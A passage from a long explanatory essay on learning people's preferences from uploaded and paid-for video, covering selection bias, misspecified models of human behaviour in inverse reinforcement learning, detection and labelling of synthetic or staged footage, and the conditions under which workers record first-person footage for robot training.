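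Survey researchers often try to correct a biased sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The Census Bureau weighted its responses by age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Such weighting works only if the people who respond resemble the people in the same group who don't. Weighting vlogs to match the population by age and country wouldn't correct the share of tidy kitchens if uploaders of every age and country prefer to show tidy ones.

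### Behaviour that is never published

Reweighting by upload rates fails when the rate is zero. Suppose a family argues on 200 of its 1,000 mornings and never uploads an argument. The learner would have to divide 0 clips by a rate of 0, which is undefined. The clips would look the same if the family never argued. Very low rates are nearly as bad. If the family uploads one argument in a thousand, a single clip counts as 1,000 mornings of arguing, and the estimate depends heavily on whether that clip exists.

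Robotics researchers face the same limit when they select training data. *Physical AI* describes methods that search old recordings for segments resembling a new task, or give extra weight to segments related to a robot's failures. These methods depend on the recordings already containing the behaviour the robot needs. Another method estimates how each demonstration affects a robot's performance, and can filter out the harmful ones. But it requires a measure of good performance, which a system still inferring people's preferences doesn't have.

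Gaps inside a recording are easier to handle. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) infer rewards from journeys with missing stretches, such as those of vehicles with intermittent GPS signals. Their method computes the likelihood of the incomplete journey directly, and it did better than conventional techniques on real data. It might help with the jump cuts in a cooking video. However, unlike a lost GPS signal, a cut may be made to hide something embarrassing.

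A recording can also leave out what the person was reacting to. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, standard inference makes B look better and a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes.

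Benac and colleagues first find the reward function that best explains the recorded decisions. They then calculate the smallest case-by-case adjustments to it that would make the remaining decisions look sensible. Large adjustments suggest that important information is missing. Researchers can use this as a warning that a collection of videos is unsuitable, but they can't use it to recover the missing information. The method also assumes that the people in the data are experts making nearly optimal decisions, so if a vlogger does something foolish for a laugh, it will treat that as a sign of missing information.

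### What else could the person have done?

A learner can infer the wrong preferences even from a complete recording if it misjudges which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice, though a cheaper and larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

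The options enter the Boltzmann model through its denominator:

P(c | R, C) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

Here c is what the person chose, C is the set of options, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. β has the same role as α earlier.

Suppose the woman in the coffee clip has run out of tea, so she can only have the sponsor's coffee or nothing. She may be a coffee lover, for whom coffee is worth 2 and tea 1, or a tea lover, for whom the values are reversed. Having nothing is worth 0 to either type. Both learners below use a β of 1 and start with even odds on the two types. After she drinks the coffee, a learner given her real options calculates a 55% probability that she is a coffee lover. A learner given coffee and tea as her options calculates 73%.

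Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from a limited set. A robot inferred how much the person disliked lava and wasting time, and then planned its own route. They compared robots that knew the person's options with robots that had the wrong list. Regret is how much less reward a robot earned with the wrong list than with the right one, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

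| Could the person take the best route on either list? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so a wrong list usually did no harm. The average of 2.06 comes from a few of the 24 trials with high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. This happens when the person picks the least bad of several poor routes and the robot's list contains only better ones. The person then appears to have chosen the longest route with the most lava, so the robot infers that they like lava.

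Freedman and colleagues also proved that some mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from their actual list of options as from the list the robot assumes, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, the expected regret is zero. They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a long list, since this makes the disastrous combination less likely. If a person does something that isn't on the list, the robot should fall back on a safe default.

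For uploaded video, a long list of options would have to include what the person could have done with the footage. The woman could have filmed another take, cut the pour or posted nothing. But a longer list does not prevent the peanut error, which comes from adding an option the shopper never considered. The safe default would seldom apply either, because a polished clip of someone making coffee doesn't look impossible under any model.

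### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

People also choose badly from the options they have. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated robots given the correct model of a person's irrationality with robots that always assumed the Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never considered a large one farther away. A robot that assumes they considered both will underestimate how much better the large one is. This suggests that odd behaviour in videos can still be informative if the learner models the right kind of oddness.

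No one has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions, then ran it in reverse to infer the rewards behind new actions. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. In another, they had no known rewards and started from a network trained to act optimally, on the assumption that people are not too far from optimal.

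The study simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. Each method's score was the percentage of the maximum reward a robot would earn by acting on the method's conclusions. The method that assumed an optimal demonstrator scored 67.0% on average, and the one that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator scored 79.7%. The version with known rewards scored 89.5%, and the version without them scored 86.4%.

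But the neural network was imprecise. With an optimal demonstrator, the learned versions earned about 87%, while an exact calculation earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact calculation earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator made random errors, and averaged 71.9% across all twelve demonstrators. Neural networks have also improved since 2019.

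A third version learned the rewards and the biases together without starting from an optimal network, and earned only 2.6%. Yet when the demonstrator was optimal, this version predicted the demonstrator's moves on new grids with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the next best version. A learner can therefore predict vloggers' behavior well even if it has learned almost nothing about their preferences.

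### Opposite preferences that fit equally well

The third version failed for a reason that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already proved. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, meaning whatever turns the person's wants into actions. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Many pairs produce the same behaviour, including these explanations of the woman making coffee:

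- She wants coffee and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid coffee and always does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing and makes coffee regardless.
- She values each of her movements for its own sake, so everything she does is perfect by definition.

This problem is worse than not knowing what happens after the camera stops, because even a learner that had watched her entire life and could predict what she would do in any situation could not tell which of these explanations is correct.

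Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity can't be resolved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes any pair (p, R) makes it describe the opposite pair, so the two are about equally simple. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or values every movement, are probably simpler than the true one, because the true one has to specify all of her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

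"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observed behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

The proof applies to a learner that assumes nothing beyond simplicity, and every practical system assumes more, so preference inference is not hopeless. Shah and colleagues went from 2.6% to 86.4% by adding the assumption that people are roughly competent. With video, the learner has to assume competence at the right task. A comedian who drops three pancakes is showing skill at comedy, and a learner that assumes skill at cooking would have to conclude that the comedian wanted the pancakes on the floor.

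### How much harm does a small error do?

Every model of people will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong inferred preferences or completely wrong ones. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this question, whereas most earlier work tried to make the models more accurate.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to record.

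The good news is that under certain conditions the error has a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how much the model's predicted choices differ from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person gets into. It is 0 if the choices are identical, and halving it halves the limit. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more clearly to changes in the reward. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that making an option more valuable never makes a person less inclined to choose it.

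Hong and colleagues tested how a learner's model of human behaviour affects the preferences it infers, using recordings of 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and a learner inferred the landing pad's location from the program's behaviour. The more closely the learner's model of the pilot matched the program, the smaller the error in the inferred location. However, the learner had to infer only this one number, and the pilot's goal of landing was already built into it.

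Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically and 0.5 when the two are nearly unrelated.

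By this measure, misjudging α is harmless, because it rescales all the rewards without changing their order. But Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. Suppose a person values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's, and so is indifferent to gaining 90 today and losing 100 tomorrow. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 will infer a loss of 98.9 from the same indifference, which is only slightly wrong. But if the gain is 90,000 and the loss 100,000, the error is about 1,100, which may exceed everything else the person cares about. The person is indifferent in both cases, so the behaviour doesn't reveal how large the error is.

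These two papers disagree less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate prove that a large error can't be ruled out, while Hong and colleagues find small errors in a few simple tests. Few people have enormous rewards that happen to cancel out, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such reward functions might avoid some of their results. But a learner trained on edited video can be badly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, as when it believes a stew takes four minutes, or about how people behave, as when it mistakes 81% for 30%. In such cases, Hong and colleagues' limit would be too loose to be reassuring.

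How accurate the inferred preferences must be also depends on their purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a robot that only needs to imitate someone can use an incorrect reward function if it leads to the right movements. A robot that will act on someone's behalf, however, needs the person's real motives.

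### Modelling the motive and staying uncertain

A learner can include the motive for filming among the things it infers. It then averages the likelihood over the possible motives m:

P(D | R) = Σ P(m) × P(D | R, m)

In the earlier sponsored-smile example, a smile raised the probability that someone liked the coffee from 50% to 75% for ordinary drinkers, but only to 51% for sponsored ones. If the learner knows only that half of such clips are sponsored, a smile raises that probability to 58%. It also raises the probability that the clip is sponsored from 50% to 70%, because sponsored drinkers smile more.

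To correct the bias, the learner has to know how common each motive is and how people behave under each one, including in takes a sponsor would never publish. Guessing the wrong motive can do more harm than ignoring motives, as Milli and Dragan prove for the case where the learner wrongly assumes that someone is teaching.

A learner that can't settle on one explanation can keep several. Suppose it considers upload ratios of 1, 10 and 100 equally likely and, for simplicity, treats the last column of the kitchen table as the value of tidying to the owner. On average, tidying is worth −0.85, so the robot should leave the kitchen alone. But under one of the three ratios, the owner would gain 1.46 from a tidy kitchen. Finding out which ratio is right is worth 1.46 / 3, or about 0.49. If interrupting the owner does less harm than that, the robot should ask. A robot that had settled on any one ratio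 would have no reason to ask.

This approach works only if the right explanation is among those the learner considers. Even then, more clips won't identify it if the other explanations predict the same clips, so the learner needs another kind of evidence, which people can provide.

### Asking people to rank videos

*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) studies whether human judgements can help a system learn from videos of uneven quality. It starts from XIRL, which learns a reward from videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task. XIRL matches corresponding moments in different videos, then rewards a new agent for getting close to how the videos end. This assumes that every video ends in success.

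In one simulated task, agents pushed three blocks into a zone. Two sticks of different lengths and a gripper supplied 200 training videos each, and a stick of a third length had to learn from them using XIRL. When all the videos showed successes, the new agent reliably pushed in all three blocks. When the videos were of mixed quality, it didn't get a single block near the zone. XIRL had matched the endings of failures with the endings of successes, so the reward rose at the end of failed attempts too.

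The researchers then added judgements about which videos were better. One method learned a reward r from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos, using the model

P(A is better than B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) is the total reward over all the frames of video A. If A's total is 3 and B's is 1, the model expects people to prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts r until the model's predictions match the judgements. Another method needed only about 600 ratings, one per video. It sorted the videos into groups of similar quality and matched up moments only within each group.

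Both methods did far better than XIRL on the mixed videos, and the one with 5,000 comparisons did slightly better than the one with 600 ratings. Neither did as well as XIRL trained only on successes, so a polished collection was best for learning a skill. Rankings matter more for inferring preferences, because they add a judgement that the footage doesn't contain.

A program, not a person, ranked the videos in this experiment. It based its judgements on the true reward, so they were perfectly consistent. It also sorted the videos into 18 levels of quality, a much finer scale than the five-point one the researchers suggest for people. The method with 600 ratings also needed examples of the finished task.

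Ranking videos accurately doesn't guarantee good behaviour. On new videos, the method with 600 ratings put 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 75% for XIRL trained on mixed videos, but the agent that learned from the ratings performed much better. The method with 5,000 comparisons got 85% of pairs right, but its agent learned to push as many blocks as possible at once and gained little from returning for the last one.

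With real videos, the result would depend on what raters were asked. "Which video did you enjoy more?" would measure engagement again, while "Which person made better coffee?" would measure skill. A household robot needs something closer to "Which of these would you want in your own kitchen?", but the answer reveals the rater's preferences, not those of the woman in the clip. Raters can also compare only what they see. Chandra and colleagues' miming lamp misled most viewers about the weight of a box, and a learner trained on those viewers' rankings would learn the same mistake.

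## Can a system tell genuine footage from staged or synthetic footage?

A learner that could recognise a performance could avoid treating it as ordinary behaviour. But people often confuse three questions about whether footage is genuine: whether a camera recorded the event, whether somebody arranged the event for the camera, and whether the people in it meant what their behaviour expressed.

A prank video of a handbag theft can be genuine in some respects and staged in others. A camera really did record a man running off with a woman's bag, but the two of them had arranged the theft beforehand. The woman acted her scream, since she knew she would get the bag back. If the man then trips over a shopping trolley on his way back and this makes her burst out laughing, her laugh is genuine. Labeling the whole clip "fake" would be accurate for the theft but not for the recording or the laugh.

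### How much video is synthetic?

*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that about 6.2 billion videos are generated with AI each year, based on counts published by AI video companies and its own measurements of two services. Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion of them. The total includes private videos, so it doesn't show how many reach a public platform. But TikTok alone had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025 (TikTok, 2025), and more than 3 billion items by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026), an industry group that sets standards for recording where media come from.

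*The TikTok AI Slop Report*, from the video-tool company Kapwing, covers a 2026 test in which researchers opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality automated content. In an earlier test on YouTube Shorts, the figure was 104 out of 500 (21%). Each test used a single account. The definition also includes some clips in which only the script and voice are artificial, and the researchers would have missed any generated video that looked convincing.

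The share of synthetic video varies widely by subject. Kapwing counted 35% slop in TikTok's science and education videos but only 1.6% in fitness and 1.3% in fashion. Search Engine Journal cites a narrower study of more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok, in which researchers could identify only 5.3% as AI-generated. The amount of synthetic video in a training corpus therefore probably depends heavily on what its makers searched for. Paliwal and colleagues found that it can be substantial even in a corpus about hands and objects.

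A synthetic clip of someone making coffee doesn't record a real person's choice. It is still some evidence of human preferences, because somebody requested it and the generator learned from videos that people made. But much of that evidence repeats what was in the training videos. If 1,000 people upload their morning routines and a generator trained on them produces 9,000 more, a learner that treats all 10,000 as independent counts the same habits many times over.

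### Records attached to the file, and marks hidden in the picture

One way to identify synthetic video is to have the generator mark it. Under C2PA's Content Credentials standard, a camera, generator or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of the file's origin and later changes. The signature lets other software check whether anyone has tampered with the record. However, the record is stored alongside the picture, so a program that copies only the picture loses the record.

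A watermark is part of the image itself. Google's SynthID, for example, makes slight changes to the pixels that viewers don't notice but Google's software can detect. The watermark can therefore survive when a platform compresses the file and strips its metadata.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how platforms use these signals. They asked ten AI tools for realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, 15 of which had machine-readable signs of their origin. They uploaded the files to four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

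Six months earlier, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had run a similar test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Share of AI uploads labelled | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |

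The platforms have probably improved, but the two tests used different files, and the later one sent only eight videos to YouTube. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, even though the files carried both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. Sometimes a platform doesn't check for the type of record that a tool attaches. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta used a type of record that the other three ignore.

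Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts wherever the platform allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read. Researchers who collect uploaded video will therefore seldom find an intact C2PA record, and should check for watermarks too. They can't check for every watermark, because TikTok adds an invisible one that only TikTok can read.

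The absence of a label is weak evidence that a camera recorded the event. Suppose that 20% of the clips on some subject are synthetic, and that platforms label 61% of those and no real ones. Among the unlabelled clips, the synthetic share is

(0.20 × 0.39) / (0.20 × 0.39 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

That is probably optimistic, because people who want to deceive viewers can remove the signals before uploading. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the platforms for terms such as "war" and "flood", and found 43 realistic fakes among 400 posts. Only 14 of the fakes (33%) had a label. At that rate, 14% of the unlabelled clips in the example would be synthetic.

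### Detectors that work until the generator changes

When the signals are missing, a detector has to rely on the pictures, and some recent results look strong. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports 97.4% average accuracy on generators absent from its detector's training data. *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) reports an average AUC of 97.6%. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated clip as more likely to be synthetic than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%.

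Independent tests have been much less encouraging. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave nine video generators the first frame and a description of each clip, and the generators produced 16,056 imitations. They compressed the real and generated clips the same way so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

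Seven established detectors had scored 67.6% to 98.6% on public benchmarks. On the new clips, their average AUC was 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. When Liang and colleagues set the detectors to flag at most 5% of real clips, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the generated ones, compared with 5% for random flagging.

The same detectors did even worse when the researchers had one of the generators work from text alone, without a real first frame. Their average AUC was 33.4%, meaning they tended to rate real clips as more suspicious than generated ones. The advantage of starting from a real frame therefore doesn't seem to explain the detectors' poor results.

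Detectors also did poorly on newer or commercial generators in other tests. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) correctly classified 86% of videos from one unfamiliar generator but did poorly on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), two general video classifiers had average AUCs of 52% and 56% on commercial generators. Liang and colleagues did not test EA-Swin, which might have done better than the detectors they chose.

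A detector can also succeed by relying on something other than the picture. Skyra, a multimodal model trained to spot generated video, receives the time of each frame along with the image. Two versions of it reached 72% and 74.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on real and generated clips). The test set paired 633 generated clips that had fooled all five human reviewers with their real counterparts. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers, both versions fell to 53.7%, so Skyra had evidently relied more on the times than on the images.

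General-purpose models did not solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues tried ten, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached about 63% balanced accuracy. Newer models may do better, but newer generators may also produce footage that is harder to detect.

Uploading makes detection harder still. Liang and colleagues imitated the effects of sharing by recompressing clips, halving their width and height, reducing them to eight frames per second and adding a news logo. Detectors of Skyra's type identified 46% of the generated clips before these changes and 1.4% after. Clips in a corpus built from uploads have already been through some of this processing.

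Human review is an unreliable fallback. Twenty reviewers correctly identified generated clips 60.3% of the time, and only 40.7% of the time for the most convincing generator, Seedance 2.0. They also mistook real clips for generated ones 22.8% of the time, so a corpus builder who relied on such reviewers would discard more than a fifth of the real footage. The clips showed crises, which viewers may have learned to distrust, so reviewers could make this mistake less often with kitchen footage.

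### Who arranged the event?

A perfect detector of generated video would still not flag the handbag prank, because the man's phone did record the scene. A C2PA record would also correctly show that the video came from a camera.

Labelling rules mostly have the same gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act refers to "generated or manipulated" images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this can include the products of ordinary editing software as well as AI. But a theft that two friends act out and film in one take seems to fall outside that wording, even if viewers believe it is real. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* likewise describes labels for realistic AI content. Since May 2026, the company has applied these labels automatically when its systems detect such content and the creator has not declared it.

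Sometimes the video itself reveals the staging, as when the prankster points to the camera in the van. But researchers often separate the reveal from the prank. Fouhey and colleagues split their vlogs at every cut. Doing the same to the prank video would put the theft and the reveal in separate training clips, and the theft clip would look like a real crime. A corpus builder can avoid this by linking each clip to the rest of its video and to the video's title and description.

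Without a reveal, a system would have to look for circumstantial evidence. Suppose that 20% of uploaded animal rescues are staged. In 90% of the staged ones, the camera is running before anyone could have known that the animal was in trouble, compared with 5% of the genuine ones. If the camera is already running, the probability of staging is

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

The same clue is worthless for a car crash filmed by a dashboard camera, which is always running. People who stage rescues can also learn to start filming late. The uploader's history would be harder to disguise, because few people repeatedly come across animals that need rescuing. The numbers above are invented, and the argument only shows which evidence is worth collecting, not how well a detector of staging would work.

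To identify sponsored clips, a learner could look for a disclosure. Consumer law in the United States and the European Union requires people to make clear when a company has paid them to promote something. The fewer people comply, the less a learner can infer from a missing disclosure, and people have a reason not to comply if viewers lose interest in labelled posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies that found viewers lost interest in posts with AI labels. They also cite a 2025 study of TikTok accounts devoted to AI content, whose owners had labelled 30% of their posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%.

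Suppose that sponsored vloggers disclose payment at a similar rate, 40%, and that half of all coffee clips are sponsored. Among clips with no disclosure, the sponsored share is then 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. In the earlier example of the smiling coffee drinker, a smile raised the probability that she liked the coffee to 58% when the learner didn't know whether she had been paid. Learning that the clip has no disclosure raises that probability only to 61%.

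### Did she mean the smile?

Even if nobody staged an event, a person in it may put on an expression. People can tell posed faces from spontaneous ones to some extent. Viewers in a study by Krumhuber and colleagues rated spontaneous expressions as more natural than posed ones, but they found actors' emotional scenes about as natural as spontaneous expressions. A vlogger who has smiled at a camera daily for years may be closer to those actors than to a volunteer told to pose.

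A program that sorts deliberate smiles from spontaneous ones would also seem less reliable outside the laboratory, even if it made no more mistakes on either kind. Suppose it classifies 80% of each correctly. If a laboratory's collection has equal numbers of both, then 80% of the smiles that the program calls spontaneous really are. If 90% of the smiles in vlogs are deliberate, the figure is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

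Researchers who use vlogs would also have trouble discovering this, because nobody knows which smiles in a stranger's upload are deliberate. In a laboratory, researchers know because they asked for the deliberate smiles. Asking viewers would only measure how genuine the smiles look.

A deliberate smile can be sincere, too. Someone who loves a present may smile broadly so that the giver can see it, while someone startled by a kettle of boiling water may smile without meaning to. If the woman in the coffee clip is paid to smile and would do so whatever she thought of the coffee, a perfect detector of deliberate smiles would usefully stop a learner from treating her smile as evidence. But the learner would still be back at 50% on whether she likes coffee.

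### Discard the performance or mark it?

Platforms have handled AI video either by keeping it out of recommendations or by labeling it. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, Snapchat has stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, while TikTok requires labels on realistic ones. YouTube states that a label alone doesn't affect whether it recommends a video or lets the creator earn money from it. Builders of training datasets have mostly discarded unwanted footage, as Pan and colleagues did with animation and video games in ZEGO.

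Discarding staged or synthetic footage makes sense when the learner can't use a label. A system that only copies movements, like Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent, will copy a flourish even if it is labeled as one. The case for discarding is strongest for synthetic video. If a generated hand passes through a mug, a robot can only learn something false about hands, and there is no person whose preferences it could infer from the clip.

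An imperfect filter misses the staged clips that look most natural. Suppose that half of 1,000 clips are staged, and that a filter removes 60% of the staged clips and 10% of the unstaged ones. That leaves 200 staged clips and 450 unstaged ones, so 31% of the filtered corpus is still staged. A learner built on the assumption that the filter caught every staged clip will treat the remaining 200 as ordinary behaviour.

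Marking flagged clips instead of discarding them keeps the 50 genuine ones that the filter flagged by mistake. The learner can also use the filter's error rates to give flagged clips an 86% probability of being staged and unflagged clips 31%, then use those probabilities directly when it averages over a person's possible motives. But someone has to measure the error rates on footage whose history is known, and keep measuring them as performers and generators improve.

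Marking staged footage also preserves its evidence about ideals and conventions. If a woman tidies her kitchen before filming, the video is good evidence of how she thinks a kitchen should look, though poor evidence of how she lives. This is a strong reason to keep staged footage for a system that learns norms, as long as the system does not treat it as a record of what people usually do.

A single "authentic" label would lose most of this benefit, so a corpus should record separately how likely it is that a camera filmed the event, that someone staged it, and that the people in it meant what they expressed. A robot could then learn from the handbag prank how a strap slides off a shoulder, and from the woman's scream, though acted, that people object to having their bags taken. A learner estimating how often thieves return bags should leave the clip out.

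## Does recording people on purpose solve the problem?

Researchers who arrange a recording know how it was made. Robotics companies have quickly adopted this approach, partly because little uploaded video shows working hands clearly and without cuts. They pay people to wear a camera while sewing, cooking or tidying up. The wearer has no viewers to entertain, and nobody edits the footage to make a better story.

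But a paid recording still has an audience. The buyer decides which activities to pay for and which clips to reject.

### What companies pay people to film

*In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that sells first-person video to robotics developers and AI laboratories. In November 2026 it launched a platform that pays people to complete recording tasks. Its camera weighs less than 45 grams and is worn on the head, chest or wrist. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing, and it wants more than 10 million by March 2027. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, pays people to record everyday tasks through its own platform. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that men and women across India are earning money by filming their domestic jobs.

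The pay for recording is low. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes a seamstress whose factory gave workers head-mounted cameras and paid them an extra 10 yuan an hour, a little over a dollar, to wear them. A Chinese gig platform paid a basic rate of 20 yuan for each hour of video that passed its checks, and up to 45 yuan with bonuses for long days. People also had to rent the camera, normally for about 39 yuan a day, so at the basic rate they needed almost two accepted hours to cover the rental. When 易 recorded half an hour of wiping tables and similar jobs, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

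Some of this footage is free for researchers to use. Lightwheel's *EgoStandard*, a planned collection of 90,000 hours from head-mounted cameras, makes up most of a larger project called EgoSuite-Open100K. The tasks range from cleaning and tidying to construction and retail work, according to Paxton's *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (2026). Lightwheel had released about a tenth of the planned total by November 2026. Another open collection, Egocentric-100K, has 100,405 hours from 14,228 factory workers.

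### Scripts, assigned tasks and ordinary shifts

These collections differ in how much instruction participants get. Charades, a 2016 collection, is at one extreme. Online workers wrote short scripts about everyday life, and workers filmed themselves acting them out at home. This solves the refrigerator problem, since a scriptwriter can have someone open one. But the scriptwriter also decides what happens next. If the script has a man take out a sandwich, eat it and smile, the clip is no evidence that he was hungry or liked the sandwich.

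Other collections assign a task and let people do it in their own way. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, EgoDex, as 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as folding laundry and tying shoelaces, while a headset tracked their hands. People have to actually tie the lace rather than pretend to, so their movements are good evidence of how to tie one. But the choice of task is not evidence of what they wanted, because the task was assigned.

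At the other extreme, researchers ask people to wear a camera and get on with their day. For Ego4D, 931 people in nine countries recorded 3,670 hours of daily life. For *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026), employees of bakeries, garment factories, repair garages and other businesses in 11 countries wore a hat with six cameras during their normal shifts of 6 to 12 hours. According to the researchers, the hat was the only change to the work, and nobody scripted, staged or repeated a task for the camera.

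Recording people during their ordinary work is a good remedy for performance. A baker has to shape the loaves whether or not anyone is filming, and customers will notice if they are badly made. It is also harder to keep up an act for an entire shift than for a two-minute clip.

However, unscripted work is still work that somebody ordered. A woman who sews collars all day for an employer does it for the wages, but a learner that took her behaviour literally would conclude that she values collars a great deal. Ego4D has less of this problem because it records daily life, where people choose much of what they do. But its participants knew they were being recorded, and someone who wears a camera at home will probably take it off before a family argument.

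How much a camera changes people's behaviour probably depends on who they think will watch. In an earlier example, a camera was always running, but hospital staff behaved much better when a colleague was present. Hughes and colleagues report that their participants volunteered, signed consent forms and received extra pay, and that nobody used the footage to judge individual workers.

Other workers have been told much less. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, a textile factory worker in southern India. Someone had told her to put on a camera for the third time, and she learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots. A worker in her position may reasonably suspect that the footage is for her supervisor, and may work faster or more neatly than usual. A learner would then mistake this extra effort,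 made out of fear of a bad report, for her ordinary standards.

### What the buyer rejects

The gig platform that 易 tried can reject part or all of a video if something blocks the view, the movements are irregular or the person doesn't finish the task. These rules make sense for a company that wants clean examples of movement, but they also give people a reason to behave differently than they normally would.

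Suppose someone has spent 20 minutes scrubbing a burnt pan and thinks it will take another ten. At home, they might leave it to soak. On the platform, finishing earns 10 yuan for the full half hour at the basic rate, while giving up may earn nothing. If giving up earns nothing, the last ten minutes are worth 10 yuan, three times the usual rate. A learner that doesn't account for the payment will infer that the person cares a lot about clean pans. If the person gives up anyway, the platform may reject the video, leaving the learner without the best evidence of how much the person valued a clean pan.

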